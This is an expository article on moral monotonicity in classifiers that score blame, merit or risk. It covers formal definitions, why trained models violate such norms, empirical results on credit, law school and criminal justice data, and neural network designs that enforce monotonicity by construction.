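# Enforcing or Auditing Moral Monotonicity in Classifiers: Methods, Costs and Contested Norms

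## What does it mean for a moral judgement to be monotonic?

Moral monotonicity is a requirement on computer models that score people or their conduct. When one morally relevant fact about a case increases and everything else stays the same, the score may move in only one direction. Suppose two drivers, both looking at their phones and both 10 km/h over the limit on the same street, each hit a cyclist. The first cyclist spends two days in hospital and the second spends nine. A classifier (a program that learns from examples how to label or score new cases) gives the first driver a blame score of 0.55 and the second a score of 0.48. The cases differ only in the harm done, yet the driver who did more harm gets the lower score.

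A *value-laden classifier* is a model whose output is, or directly serves as, a judgement of blame, desert, need, merit or harmfulness. Many such models officially predict a fact, such as who will pass the bar exam, but the prediction serves as a judgement of merit once a law school ranks its applicants by it. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) lists employment, credit, criminal justice and government services among the fields that already use automated decisions, and shows that finding a fact and judging a breach of a rule are different tasks even for people. In its experiments, two groups saw the same items, such as pictures of dogs. One group ticked the features it saw, such as whether the dog was large. The other read a building's rule against those features and said whether the dog broke it. For dogs and for school meals, the first group's ticks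 implied a violation 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the second group judged there to be one.

Language models now produce such judgements in plain words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examines their verdicts on who is at fault in everyday conflicts: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models rate on a five-point scale how responsible patients are for harmful behaviour. Developers sometimes say that such a model only describes what people think. Jiang and colleagues said this of Delphi, their model for answering ethical questions, but *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that generates moral judgements cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The objection seems right, at least where somebody acts on the output.

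### The formula and its variants

*Normative monotonicity* is a norm of this form: all else equal, raising one input must never move the score in the wrong direction. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, write the score as f(x, z), where z is the input of ethical interest, say the harm done, and x stands for all the other inputs. The model satisfies the norm if

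f(x, z + d) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every d > 0.

If f is differentiable in z, this means that ∂f(x, z)/∂z ≥ 0 at every x and z. For an input that ought to lower the score, such as the precautions a driver took, the inequality is reversed.

The condition is demanding because it must hold for every x, including combinations of inputs that appear in no training case. A model can therefore satisfy the norm on all of its training data and still violate it elsewhere. Wang and Gupta's trained models violated norms that few people would dispute, perhaps because some regions of the data had few cases.

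The formula allows the score to stay flat while the input rises, so it describes *weak* monotonicity. *Strict* monotonicity replaces ≥ with >, so the score must change whenever the input does. Parking fines are weakly monotonic. According to Hessisches Ministerium für Wirtschaft's *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), an official German brochure on traffic penalties, a driver pays €20 for overstaying a parking meter by up to 30 minutes, €25 for up to an hour, €30 for up to two hours, €35 for up to three and €40 beyond that. The fine is the same for 35 minutes as for 55, and it stops rising once the driver has overstayed by more than three hours.

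The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham thought flat stretches like these were a defect. In *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, a chapter of his treatise on morals and legislation, he argues that if ten blows bring no more punishment than five, the second five go unpunished, and a man who has struck five will go on. But he also accepted that people cannot keep a very finely graded code in mind, and he was willing to give up a little proportion for simplicity, which is what the parking scale does.

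A norm rarely covers every input. *Partial* monotonicity constrains some inputs and leaves the rest unconstrained. For example, a university may require that a higher exam mark never hurt an applicant but take no view on whether more years in their current job should help. *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness* (Cole and Williamson, 2019) divides the inputs this way, and the designer has to decide which ones to constrain.

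*Pairwise* monotonicity concerns the relative weight of two inputs: one must count at least as much as the other. The usual example is a criminal record, in which a felony (a serious crime) should weigh at least as much as a misdemeanour (a minor one). With F felonies, M misdemeanours and other inputs x, Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, require that

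f(F, M + c, x) ≤ f(F + c, M, x) for every c > 0.

Adding c felonies must therefore lead to a score at least as high as adding c misdemeanours. Chen and Ye call the condition strong if it holds from any starting counts, and weak if it only has to hold when the two counts start out equal. They think felonies and misdemeanours call for the strong form. Their example of the weak form is late payments, where a recent one should count for more than an old one. The effect of one more late payment depends on how many there already are, so a fair comparison has to start from the same number of each. "Weak" here does not refer to whether the score can have flat stretches. Neither form has much to do with the "pairwise monotonicity" of *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025), which concerns whether training a language model on a preference for one response over another improves the first response's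 score relative to the second's.

### What counts as a violation

A *violation* is a pair of cases that differ only in the constrained input and that the model scores in the wrong order. Here are drivers A and B from the beginning, with two more who were also looking at their phones but kept to the speed limit. The scores are invented.

| Driver | Victim's days in hospital | Speed over the limit (km/h) | Blame score |
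|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 0.55 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0.48 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0.40 |

A and B form a violation. C and D have the same score, so they violate the strict norm but not the weak one. A norm about harm, all else equal, does not cover A and D, even though D did more harm and has a much lower score, because D was also driving more slowly.

"All else equal" refers only to the inputs that the model receives. Without the speed column, the inputs for A and D differ only in harm. A lower score for D would then violate monotonicity, no matter how carefully D had been driving. Wang and Gupta take the inputs as given but add that having the best possible set matters.

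Many ethical questions involve pairs like A and D. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* repeats the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's question of whether it is worse to destroy a city through negligence or to wound one policeman on purpose. Destroying the city involves far more harm, but wounding the policeman involves more culpability. A model could fully satisfy a norm about harm and a norm about culpability and still rank either act as worse.

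### Why anyone would hold such a norm

People defend these norms on three quite different grounds, and often on more than one at once.

One reason for a monotonicity norm is that the outcome being predicted does rise with the input. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*, argue that a more severe past event is a strong indicator of future behaviour, and that information generally loses importance with age. A norm held for this reason is background knowledge and is most useful where data are sparse.

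Another is entitlement, where the person who receives the score has a legitimate complaint whatever the statistics show. Cole and Williamson use the term "score resentment" for the complaint of someone who gets a worse outcome than a person who differs only in having worse attributes, as when a lender rejects one applicant but approves an otherwise identical one who asked to borrow more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a corresponding demand in the theory of punishment, "ordinal proportionality", which requires that more serious crimes bring more severe punishment than less serious ones. Some philosophers, however, deny that the harm actually caused makes a wrong more serious.

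The law can also create this kind of entitlement. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a lender's scoring system to use age if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". But if the system assigns points for age, applicants aged 62 or over must get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. The rule does not set an order among younger applicants.

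The last ground is incentives. Bentham wanted punishments scaled so that a person choosing between two offences would have reason to prefer the lesser, and a person set on one offence would have reason to do no more damage than it required. Chen and Ye give an example from credit scoring in which a model creates the opposite incentive. The model estimates the probability of default by adding a contribution from the number of debts more than 60 days overdue to one from the number 30 to 59 days overdue. One long-overdue debt contributes 0.3, two contribute 0.4, and one shorter-overdue debt contributes 0.2. The model fits its training data exactly, because no borrower in the data had one debt of each kind. It would give such a borrower 0.5, which is higher than the 0.4 for two long-overdue debts, so the borrower would do better to leave the newer debt unpaid for another month. Once borrowers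 learn to avoid having one of each, no new data will correct the model.

The incentive argument depends on people knowing roughly how the score responds and acting on that knowledge. Bentham answered the worry that they won't by arguing that everyone calculates to some degree, and most reliably about money. If he was right, the argument is better suited to debts and parking than to hitting someone in anger.

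The reason for holding a norm hardly matters while the norm fits the data. But suppose a large, clean data set showed that minor thefts predict reoffending better than violent felonies do. Anyone who held the felony norm because it predicts well should give it up. Someone who held it because graver wrongs deserve graver treatment would have no new reason to reject it, though they might start to wonder whether it belongs in a reoffending score. The data set would be mostly irrelevant to someone worried about incentives, since it records what people did under the old scores and they may behave differently under new ones.

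Chen and Zhang support each of their norms with more than one argument, which becomes a problem when the arguments conflict. For late payments, they say which argument takes priority. A model should not weigh old lapses above recent ones, even if the data support doing so, because forgiveness matters and people need a chance to improve. Similarly, under the American age rule, a lender who found that older applicants defaulted more often still could not give their age a negative value.

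The reason for the norm also affects how a developer should interpret a loss of accuracy. Wang and Gupta note that a monotonicity constraint can lower test accuracy when the training and test data are biased. A loss on sound data counts against a norm that rests on prediction. If the norm rests on entitlement, the developer should accept the loss, which may also be a sign that something is wrong with the data.

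### Direction and similarity

A better-known principle in this area is to treat similar cases similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) turned it into mathematics as a Lipschitz condition, a cap on how fast a function can change. For any two people u and v, as Cole and Williamson restate it,

d(f(u), f(v)) ≤ D(u, v),

where D measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand and d measures how different their outcomes are. The condition limits the size of a difference and leaves its direction open. Say that D puts drivers A and B at a distance of 0.10. Their scores differ by 0.07, so they pass, and they would pass just as well with the two scores exchanged. Monotonicity has the opposite gap. A blame score that jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 between the ninth and the tenth day in hospital would satisfy it completely.

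The theory of punishment distinguishes the same two ideas. *Commensurability and Crime Prevention* separates parity, which requires equally severe punishment for equally blameworthy conduct, from ordinal proportionality, which governs the ranking and spacing of penalties. A designer can want both. Cole and Williamson suggest adding the Lipschitz condition to a monotonic model that has some free inputs, so that the score does not jump arbitrarily as those inputs change.

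*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher 2021) challenges the similarity principle with the example of a college admissions system that recommends rejecting everybody. The system treats similar applicants similarly, yet capable applicants can rightly complain. It passes every weak monotonicity test, since a constant score never moves in the wrong direction. Fleisher also objects that applying the similarity principle requires prior moral judgements about how alike two people are. Monotonicity requires moral judgements too, but more modest ones. Someone has to decide which direction each constrained input may move the score, but not how alike people are.

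Neither principle is enough for overall fairness. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a paper on credit risk, warns that a monotonic score can still have unequal effects on different groups, because the constraint governs the direction of each input's effect, not the error rates within each group. The constraint also does not govern calibration, the match between predicted and actual frequencies.

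### Acting on a norm

A developer who accepts a norm of this kind can enforce it through the model's architecture, so that no setting of the trainable parameters can produce a violation. The developer can instead penalize violations during training, which makes them rarer but does not rule them out. A third option is to train the model without these constraints and audit it afterwards, either by scoring sample pairs of cases or by verification, a computation that either proves there is no violation in a stated range of inputs or finds one.

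*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on auditing alone. It classes checking a finished network as co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known, and it treats building the norm in, or repairing violations during training, as the reasonable response. That argument is good as long as nobody doubts the norm. If the norm is contested, a design that rules out every violation also rules out any case in which the "wrong" order was right, and the developer has to decide whether such cases exist before seeing what the data would have shown.

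## How do trained classifiers come to break norms that nobody disputes?

Some monotonicity norms are hard to dispute. No law school wants to mark applicants down for better grades, and no lender wants to reward people for paying later. Trained models do both because training adjusts their parameters only to match predictions to labels as closely as possible on average. It doesn't check how the model orders two cases that differ in one input. Where the data contain many cases and a strong trend, the model will usually reproduce the trend. Where cases are few or the trend is weak, violating the norm may not reduce accuracy, and may even increase it slightly.

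Wang and Gupta were the first to propose in full that such violations be treated as an ethical problem and ruled out with constraints, though Cole and Williamson connected monotonicity with fairness at about the same time. Wang and Gupta ran experiments on three public data sets, mostly with generalized additive models. Such a model gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights of the curves, so anyone can plot the effect of grades or late payments separately. Each curve had 20 adjustable points. They trained on 70% of each data set, chose the learning rate on another 10% and tested on the remaining 20%.

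### Few examples at the extremes

Wang and Gupta trained a two-layer neural network to predict which law students would pass the bar exam from their undergraduate grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The training set contained 19,064 of the 27,234 students in the law school data. For applicants with an LSAT score of 15, the network rated a grade average of 2.7 higher than one of 3.5. For applicants with a grade average of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 higher than one of 15. Gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, also penalized some applicants for better results.

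Hardly any of the nineteen thousand students are near these points, although the sample is large for a model with two inputs. A tutorial from TensorFlow, the open-source machine-learning project whose software Wang and Gupta used, repeats part of their work. In the December 2024 log of the tutorial, *Shape Constraints for Ethics with Tensorflow Lattice*, the training set has 15,980 students, with a mean LSAT score of 36.8, a standard deviation of 5.5 and a minimum of 11. A score of 15 is about four standard deviations below the mean, and a score of 10 is below the minimum. A network still produces an output for such scores, and a few unusual students nearby can determine it.

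The credit data show the same problem in a single input. They cover 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users in 2005, labeled by whether they defaulted. Only 122 of the roughly 21,000 training cases were three or more months behind on payments. Suppose twenty of these people were five months behind and the true default rate at that point was 70%. The observed rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points, so it could easily come out below the rate for people two months behind. The additive model without constraints followed the noisy averages and predicted fewer defaults among people five or six months overdue than among people two or three months overdue.

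Chen and Zhang point out that inputs connected with punishment, such as past crimes or missed payments, tend to become sparse at high values in this way. Most people have none and very few have many. A model therefore has the least evidence about the most serious cases.

### Noise on a nearly flat curve

Scarcity does more damage where the true curve rises slowly. Many effects flatten out as the input grows: the first missed payment changes a lender's expectations a lot, the sixth hardly at all. Chen and Zhang simulated this with a curve that always rises,

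y = log(c + x) + noise,

where x is a count such as the number of past offences. A larger c makes the curve flatter. The noise has standard deviation σ, and x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so a small λ leaves few cases with high counts. They drew 10,000 cases, averaged y at each value of x from 0 to 4, and checked whether the averages ever fell. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting.

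| What they varied | Values | Share of data sets in which the averages fell somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness c (σ = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 1.8%, 10.4%, 15.8%, 21.6% |
| Noise σ (c = 10, λ = 0.5) | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7%, 8.3%, 20.1%, 24.9% |
| Mean count λ (c = 10, σ = 0.2) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 29.8%, 20.1%, 7.9%, 3.4% |

The setting c = 10, σ = 0.2, λ = 0.5 occurs in every row, with results between 7.9% and 10.4%, so the rates are only accurate to one or two percentage points. On average, about 126 of the 10,000 cases have x = 3 and only 16 have x = 4. The true rise between the two is log(14/13), or 0.074. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.2 × √(1/126 + 1/16), or 0.053. With that standard error, the order would reverse about 8% of the time, which is close to the observed rates. Lower values of x have far more cases, and the order between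 them almost never reverses, so nearly all the reversals come from the 16 or so cases with x = 4.

Pairwise norms were broken much more often. Chen and Zhang added a second input and gave the first a weight of 1.2 and the second 1.0, so the first truly counts for more. The averages broke the simple norm for the first input in 5.4% of data sets and for the second in 21.6%. They broke the pairwise norm in 69.2%. At the last step, the true advantage of the first input is only about 0.015, while the sampling error of the comparison is around 0.09, so the result there is close to chance. A norm that compares felonies with misdemeanours is therefore much harder to learn from data than a norm about felonies alone, even when both are true.

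These percentages describe averages in the data. A trained model may do better, because an inflexible one, such as a straight line, cannot follow every dip. Flexible models can follow the dips, and people usually choose them for that flexibility.

### Biased labels

A model can also learn a reversal that is present in the labels. Wang and Gupta illustrate this with a hypothetical model that predicts a recruiter's score for a résumé from the applicant's years of experience. The fitted curve falls at the upper end because the recruiters in the example discriminated against older applicants. It also dips at the lower end because the model has overfitted, and the two dips look alike on a plot. Labels for blame or harmfulness also come from people, whose judgements can be distorted too.

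Wang and Gupta's third experiment probably contains a real case. It uses data from DonorsChoose.org, an American website where teachers ask for money for classroom projects. The data cover 619,327 requests, and the label records whether the site classed a project as "exciting", which depended partly on whether donors had funded it in full. The site classed 5.91% of projects as exciting. Wang and Gupta wanted a ranking that would favour poorer schools and projects reaching more students, all else equal. Without constraints, their additive model on these two inputs gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools one level less poor, whatever the number of students. It also scored projects for 30 to 100 students above projects for more than 100.

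A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, given over 430,000 training cases. More likely, the label does not measure need. Donors are free to prefer a small project at a better-off school, and a model that predicts their choices well will reproduce that preference. It is debatable whether such a label is "biased". It accurately reflects donors' choices, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses it to decide which schools deserve attention.

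### Facts missing from the inputs

Clean data with unbiased labels can still produce a violation. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7, so its best students have the same grade as mediocre students elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 students in the data have a 2.7. The 600 from this university pass the bar 97% of the time and the other 400 pass 88% of the time, so the overall pass rate at 2.7 is 93.4%. If students with a 3.0, all from other universities, pass 91% of the time, then the best prediction from grades alone is lower for a 3.0 than for a 2.7.

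The model has made no statistical mistake, but it lacks the name of the university. Adding that input would remove the reversal, because at every other university better grades go with better results. A monotonicity constraint would also remove it, but strong students from the generous university would still share a score with weaker students from elsewhere. Adding the missing input is therefore the better remedy where the developer can get it.

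More data would help with only some of these causes. A hundred thousand more law students would give the network some evidence about LSAT scores of 15 and reduce the noise on a flat curve. But more résumés scored by the same recruiters, or more students from the same universities, would only make the models' estimates of the age penalty and the bump at 2.7 more precise.

### How little accuracy the violations bought

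If violations reflected something important in the data, removing them should make predictions noticeably worse. Wang and Gupta compared additive models with and without constraints. For school funding, they used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Inputs | Constraints | Training result, without → with | Test result, without → with |
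|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school (accuracy) | 2 | 2 | 94.93% → 94.90% | 94.89% → 94.97% |
| Credit default (accuracy) | 2 | 1 | 82.07% → 82.06% | 81.55% → 81.60% |
| Credit default (accuracy) | 24 | 6 | 82.44% → 82.35% | 82.02% → 80.86% |
| School funding (AUC) | 2 | 2 | 0.520 → 0.514 | 0.517 → 0.518 |
| School funding (AUC) | 28 | 2 | 0.752 → 0.751 | 0.746 → 0.746 |

The law school result is less informative than it looks. In the full data set, 94.86% of students passed, so predicting a pass for everybody would be about as accurate as any of these models. On the test set, the neural network reached 94.89% and the boosted trees 94.80%. The 0.08-point gain from the constraints is about four students. The two-input funding model barely beats guessing with or without constraints. The 28-input funding model is better evidence because it predicts much better than guessing and lost no accuracy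 under the constraints.

In TensorFlow's tutorial, which used a more flexible type of model, accuracy changed just as little, from 94.80% to 94.87% for the law school model and from 81.68% to 81.72% for the two-input credit model. The tutorial's code for the credit model also constrains marital status, so that predicted risk cannot fall as the category number rises. Nobody defends such a norm, and the constraint seems to be a mistake, but it can't be detected from the accuracy figures.

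The exception is the 24-input credit model, whose test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86% with six constraints, one for each month's repayment status. The tutorial does not repeat this experiment. Wang and Gupta attributed the fall to "the randomness of the sample", because training accuracy had hardly changed. The test set had about 6,000 cases, so an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 6000), or 0.5 percentage points. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of that size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 0.7 points. The fall of 1.16 points would then be 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly one time in ten.

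But both models were presumably tested on the same 6,000 people, which makes chance a much weaker explanation. The gap in correct answers depends only on the cases where one model is right and the other wrong. If there are m of these, the standard error of the gap is about √m. The actual gap was about 70 answers, which would be within the usual 95% range of chance only if m exceeded about 1,275, more than a fifth of the test set. Wang and Gupta do not report m, but two additive models with the same inputs and nearly the same training accuracy would normally disagree far less often. If they disagreed on 10% of cases, the gap would be 2.9 standard errors.

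So an unlucky draw of test cases probably did not cause the fall, but something peculiar to a single training run might have. The constrained model lost 1.5 points between training and test data and the unconstrained one only 0.4, which is odd because a constraint normally leaves less room for overfitting. Or the constraints may really reduce accuracy on these data. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained boosted trees on the same Taiwanese records, with nine constrained inputs and 9,000 test cases, and compared the constrained and unconstrained versions on the same resampled cases. The constraints lowered AUC by 0.8% to 1.2%, depending on the software, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. AUC and accuracy are different measures, and the constraints were not identical, but a small real loss of accuracy now looks more likely than none.

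### When misdemeanours outweigh felonies

The example with the most obvious moral content comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to guide bail, sentencing and parole. The news organization ProPublica published records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and Chen and Zhang used 7,214 of these records to train their own models to predict who would commit another crime within two years. They left out race, sex and the COMPAS score.

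The violations were already present in the raw data. Defendants with three juvenile misdemeanours reoffended much less often than those with two, and defendants with two juvenile misdemeanours reoffended more often than those with two juvenile felonies. Most defendants had no juvenile charges, and so few had more than three that Chen and Zhang treated any higher number as three. They then trained an additive model in which a small neural network fits each curve, and it gave juvenile misdemeanours much more weight than juvenile felonies. To correct the model, they added a penalty for violations and increased its weight until the penalty term fell to zero. They did the same for three other data sets.

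| Data | Violation in the uncorrected additive model | Error, before → after | AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Misdemeanours outweigh felonies | 34.0% → 33.4% | 71.5% → 71.7% |
| Law school | Better first-year law grades can lower the score | 8.9% → 8.8% | 88.9% → 88.9% |
| Lung surgery | A cough outweighs coughing blood or breathlessness as a sign of danger | 20.5% → 20.5% | 64.8% → 66.2% |
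| Home-equity credit | Recent late payments break both the simple and the pairwise norm | 27.3% → 27.0% | 80.0% → 80.1% |

None of these differences shows that the correction improves predictions. On COMPAS, the corrected model made 11 fewer errors among 1,803 test defendants, a difference well within chance. A model that put misdemeanours above felonies predicted reoffending about as well as one that put felonies first, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to notice which one they had.

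The surgery data are weaker still. They cover 470 patients, 70 of whom died within a year. In the test set, 16 of 117 patients died, and both additive models missed all 16 while predicting eight deaths among the survivors. A plain neural network that predicted no deaths had the lowest error, 13.7%. With so few deaths, the data can hardly establish whether a cough is more dangerous than coughing blood.

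The additive form of a model can also cause violations, as in Chen and Ye's example of the overdue debts. They found the same problem in the COMPAS records. In their unconstrained additive model, one past felony contributed 0.41 to the score, two contributed 0.40 and three contributed 0.37. One misdemeanour contributed 0.24, so a defendant with one of each got 0.65, far more than a defendant with three felonies. They then required both contributions to rise with the number of offences, and the felony contribution to rise at least as fast as the misdemeanour contribution at equal counts. A defendant with one of each still got 0.50, while a defendant with two felonies got 0.37. The first offence of either kind carries most of the weight, and an additive model cannot reduce the weight of a misdemeanour when the defendant already has a felony, however much data it is trained on.

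### Violations in current models

These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used tiny models. Chen and Zhang's networks, for example, had a single hidden layer of two units. Tabular foundation models have since become competitive on data in rows and columns. A developer trains such a model once on many tables, and it then makes predictions for a new table from labelled examples included in the input.

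*Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) measures how often two such models, MITRA and TabPFN, break an order that holds by definition. The models estimate the probability that a person has not died, defaulted or had some other event by a given time, which cannot rise as time passes. They made a separate estimate for each point in time, with no constraint linking the estimates. The comparison covered 54 data sets, most of them small, and included XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

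| Model | Cases with a violation, 5 time intervals | Cases with a violation, 20 time intervals | Average size of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRA | 1.5% | 9.1% | 0.006 |
| TabPFN | 2.8% | 9.5% | 0.009 |
| XGBoost | 4.7% | 38.6% | 0.013 |

The newer models did better than boosted trees, and all the violations were small, around one percentage point of probability. The number of violations grew as the time points moved closer together, as one would expect from the simulation, because the true probabilities at neighbouring points differ less and a smaller error can reverse their order. A finer grid also gives each case more chances to fail. This norm is logical, and the data support it everywhere. Norms with weaker support, such as the one about felonies and misdemeanours, may well fail more often.

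Two other recent results are consistent with this account. Koklev's unconstrained XGBoost model of the Taiwanese data still sometimes predicted lower risk as repayment delays grew, five years after Wang and Gupta described the problem. *Talking Trees* (2025) reports almost no cases with a violation in decision trees that the language model GPT-5 built under instructions to respect given directions, and more in ordinary decision trees.

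Newer models may also break these norms for a reason specific to them. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tests TabPFN on a problem with one input and two training cases, at −1 and +1, with opposite labels. A standard logistic curve would rise steadily across the whole range. TabPFN's predicted probability wiggles slightly between the two points and drifts back towards uncertainty outside them. The paper leaves open whether this behaviour suits the data TabPFN learned from or is an artefact of its design. Greater uncertainty far from the data is reasonable in a forecast, but in a blame score it could give an act more harmful than any in the training set a milder score than a less harmful act.

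## How can a model be built so that it cannot break the norm?

A developer can rule out violations by limiting which functions the model can compute. This limit does not depend on the training data, so it also holds for acts more harmful than any in the data. The oldest version for neural networks, from 1993, puts one condition on the network's weights and one on its activation functions.

### Non-negative weights

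A neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants called biases and applies an activation function σ to every sum:

h = σ(Wx + b).

The most common activation is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. If no weight is negative and the activation σ never decreases, the network is monotonic in every input.

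When one input rises, so that x becomes x′, and the others stay the same, the sums in the first layer change by W(x′ − x). This change has no negative entries, and σ preserves the order, so every output of the first layer is at least as high as before. Those outputs are the inputs of the second layer, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn, so the score cannot fall. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the formal proof by induction. The biases may have either sign because they cancel in the comparison, as *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes.

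Ordinary training would soon push some weights below zero. The usual solution is to let training adjust an unrestricted number v and to use v², |v| or exp(v) as the weight. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) instead resets negative weights to zero, or to a small number near it, after each update. It also notes that requiring non-negative weights is stricter than necessary, since a network with a negative weight can still be monotonic.

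A norm that covers only some inputs needs less. Take a small network with two inputs, the victim's days in hospital z and the driver's years of experience e. More harm must never lower the blame score. Experience is free, because people could reasonably blame an experienced driver more or less than a beginner. The weights are invented:

h₁ = ReLU(0.3z − 0.2e)
h₂ = ReLU(0.1z + 0.1e − 1)
score = 0.2 + 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂

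| Years of experience | Score, 2 days in hospital | Score, 9 days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

More harm raises the score in every row, while more experience first lowers it and then raises it. Only the first-layer weights on e can take any value. The weights on h₁ and h₂ must stay non-negative, because h₁ and h₂ also depend on harm. If the weight on h₂ were −0.1, a driver with 20 years' experience would get a score of 0.08 for two days in hospital and 0.01 for nine.

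In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) turn this into a general layer. The developer marks each input with 1 if increasing it must never lower the score, −1 if increasing it must never raise the score, and 0 if it is free. The first layer then fixes the signs of its weights to match. In a second design, the free inputs first go through a network of any kind, even a language model, whose outputs then feed into the monotonic part.

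This freedom can undermine the norm in practice. Suppose the free inputs include the victim's hospital bill, which grows with the length of the stay. The model could then give lower scores to longer stays in nearly every real pair of cases without a violation, because the two bills are never equal.

### Why plain ReLU networks cannot level off

In a network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations, each further unit of harm must add at least as much to the score as the one before, which is a serious flaw. This happens because ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights, or applying ReLU to a convex function, gives another convex function. The score is therefore convex in the constrained inputs, however many layers the network has.

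The German parking fines are a simple example of a rule that a convex model cannot fit. A driver pays €20 for overstaying by half an hour, €40 for three and a half hours and €40 for six and a half. On a convex curve, the value at the midpoint cannot exceed the average of the two ends, which is €30 here. The convex model with the smallest maximum error would charge €25, €35 and €45, which is €5 out at every point. Adding neurons doesn't help. When Runje and Shankaranarayana fitted the curve x³, which is concave below zero, going from 2 neurons to 32 brought no significant improvement.

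The sigmoid at the end of most classifiers, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, hardly helps, because a convex curve that has begun to rise never stops rising. The probability can therefore level off only near 1, so the model cannot produce a blame score that settles at 0.6 for all serious injuries.

One old remedy is to use the sigmoid as the activation inside the network too, since it flattens at both ends. With enough layers, such a network can approximate any continuous monotonic function on a bounded range. But it is hard to train, because units can start out on the flat parts of the curve, where the training signal almost vanishes (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). Its output also has a ceiling, so it cannot continue a trend far beyond the data.

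Joseph Sill's min-max network of the late 1990s avoids curved activations altogether. It sorts linear functions with non-negative weights into groups, takes the largest value in each group and then takes the smallest of these. For example,

score = min(max(0.2, 0.05z), 0.6)

stays at 0.2 up to four days in hospital, rises to 0.6 at twelve days and remains there. Maxima and minima of non-decreasing functions are non-decreasing, so the norm holds. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, recount Sill's proof that such networks can approximate every monotonic function of inputs between 0 and 1. Training is again the weak point, because only one of the linear functions determines the score of any given case, and the others learn nothing from it. Runje and Shankaranarayana say that nobody uses these networks in practice. That may be changing: a smoothed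 version from 2024 trains better, and *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) builds a new design around the same maxima and minima, with small monotonic networks between them.

Runje and Shankaranarayana's own solution is to use three activations in the same layer. Some neurons keep ReLU, max(0, u). Others use its mirror image min(0, u), which rises and then stays flat. The rest use a bounded function, which for ReLU simply cuts u off at −1 and 1. All three are non-decreasing, so the proof above still holds, and one mirrored neuron is enough for a levelling penalty:

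0.6 + 0.05 × min(0, z − 12)

rises until the twelfth day and then stops. The proof that the network can approximate any continuous monotonic function relies only on the bounded activation, yet networks made up mostly of the other two were easier to train and more accurate. The developer has to choose how many neurons get each activation. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Scalable Monotonic Neural Networks*, avoid that choice with a single activation for the constrained inputs, a ReLU capped at a maximum value, and exponentials as weights.

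Sartor and colleagues proved that the bounded activation is unnecessary. Feeding a mirrored ReLU into an ordinary one gives

max(0, 1 + min(0, αz − 0.5)),

which is 0 when αz is below −0.5, 1 when it is above 0.5 and a straight ramp in between. A large α makes the ramp almost a vertical step, and a sum of steps can follow any rising curve. For several inputs, three hidden layers that alternate between the two activations are enough to fit any finite set of points that respects the norm.

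A stranger result follows from this. Making every weight non-positive removes the convexity limit, even with plain ReLU throughout. If W₁ and W₂ have no positive entries, then

W₂ ReLU(W₁x) = |W₂| min(0, |W₁|x),

so the two minus signs cancel and leave a mirrored ReLU behind. Four layers of this kind can approximate any monotonic function. They can also fail to train at all: if the biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, the first layer outputs nothing but zeros. Sartor and colleagues therefore recommend a layer that accepts weights of either sign:

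y = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives something that rises. The sign of a weight now decides on which side the curve flattens and has no influence on the direction. Standard starting values worked without special tuning. It remains an open question whether activations that never flatten could also be used.

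### Curves, grids and trees

Other models have parameters that are easier to interpret, so the developer can constrain their order directly. In an additive model whose curves join adjustable points with straight lines, a curve is non-decreasing exactly when no point is lower than the one before it. But the model only adds the curves up, so harm has the same effect whether the driver was careful or reckless.

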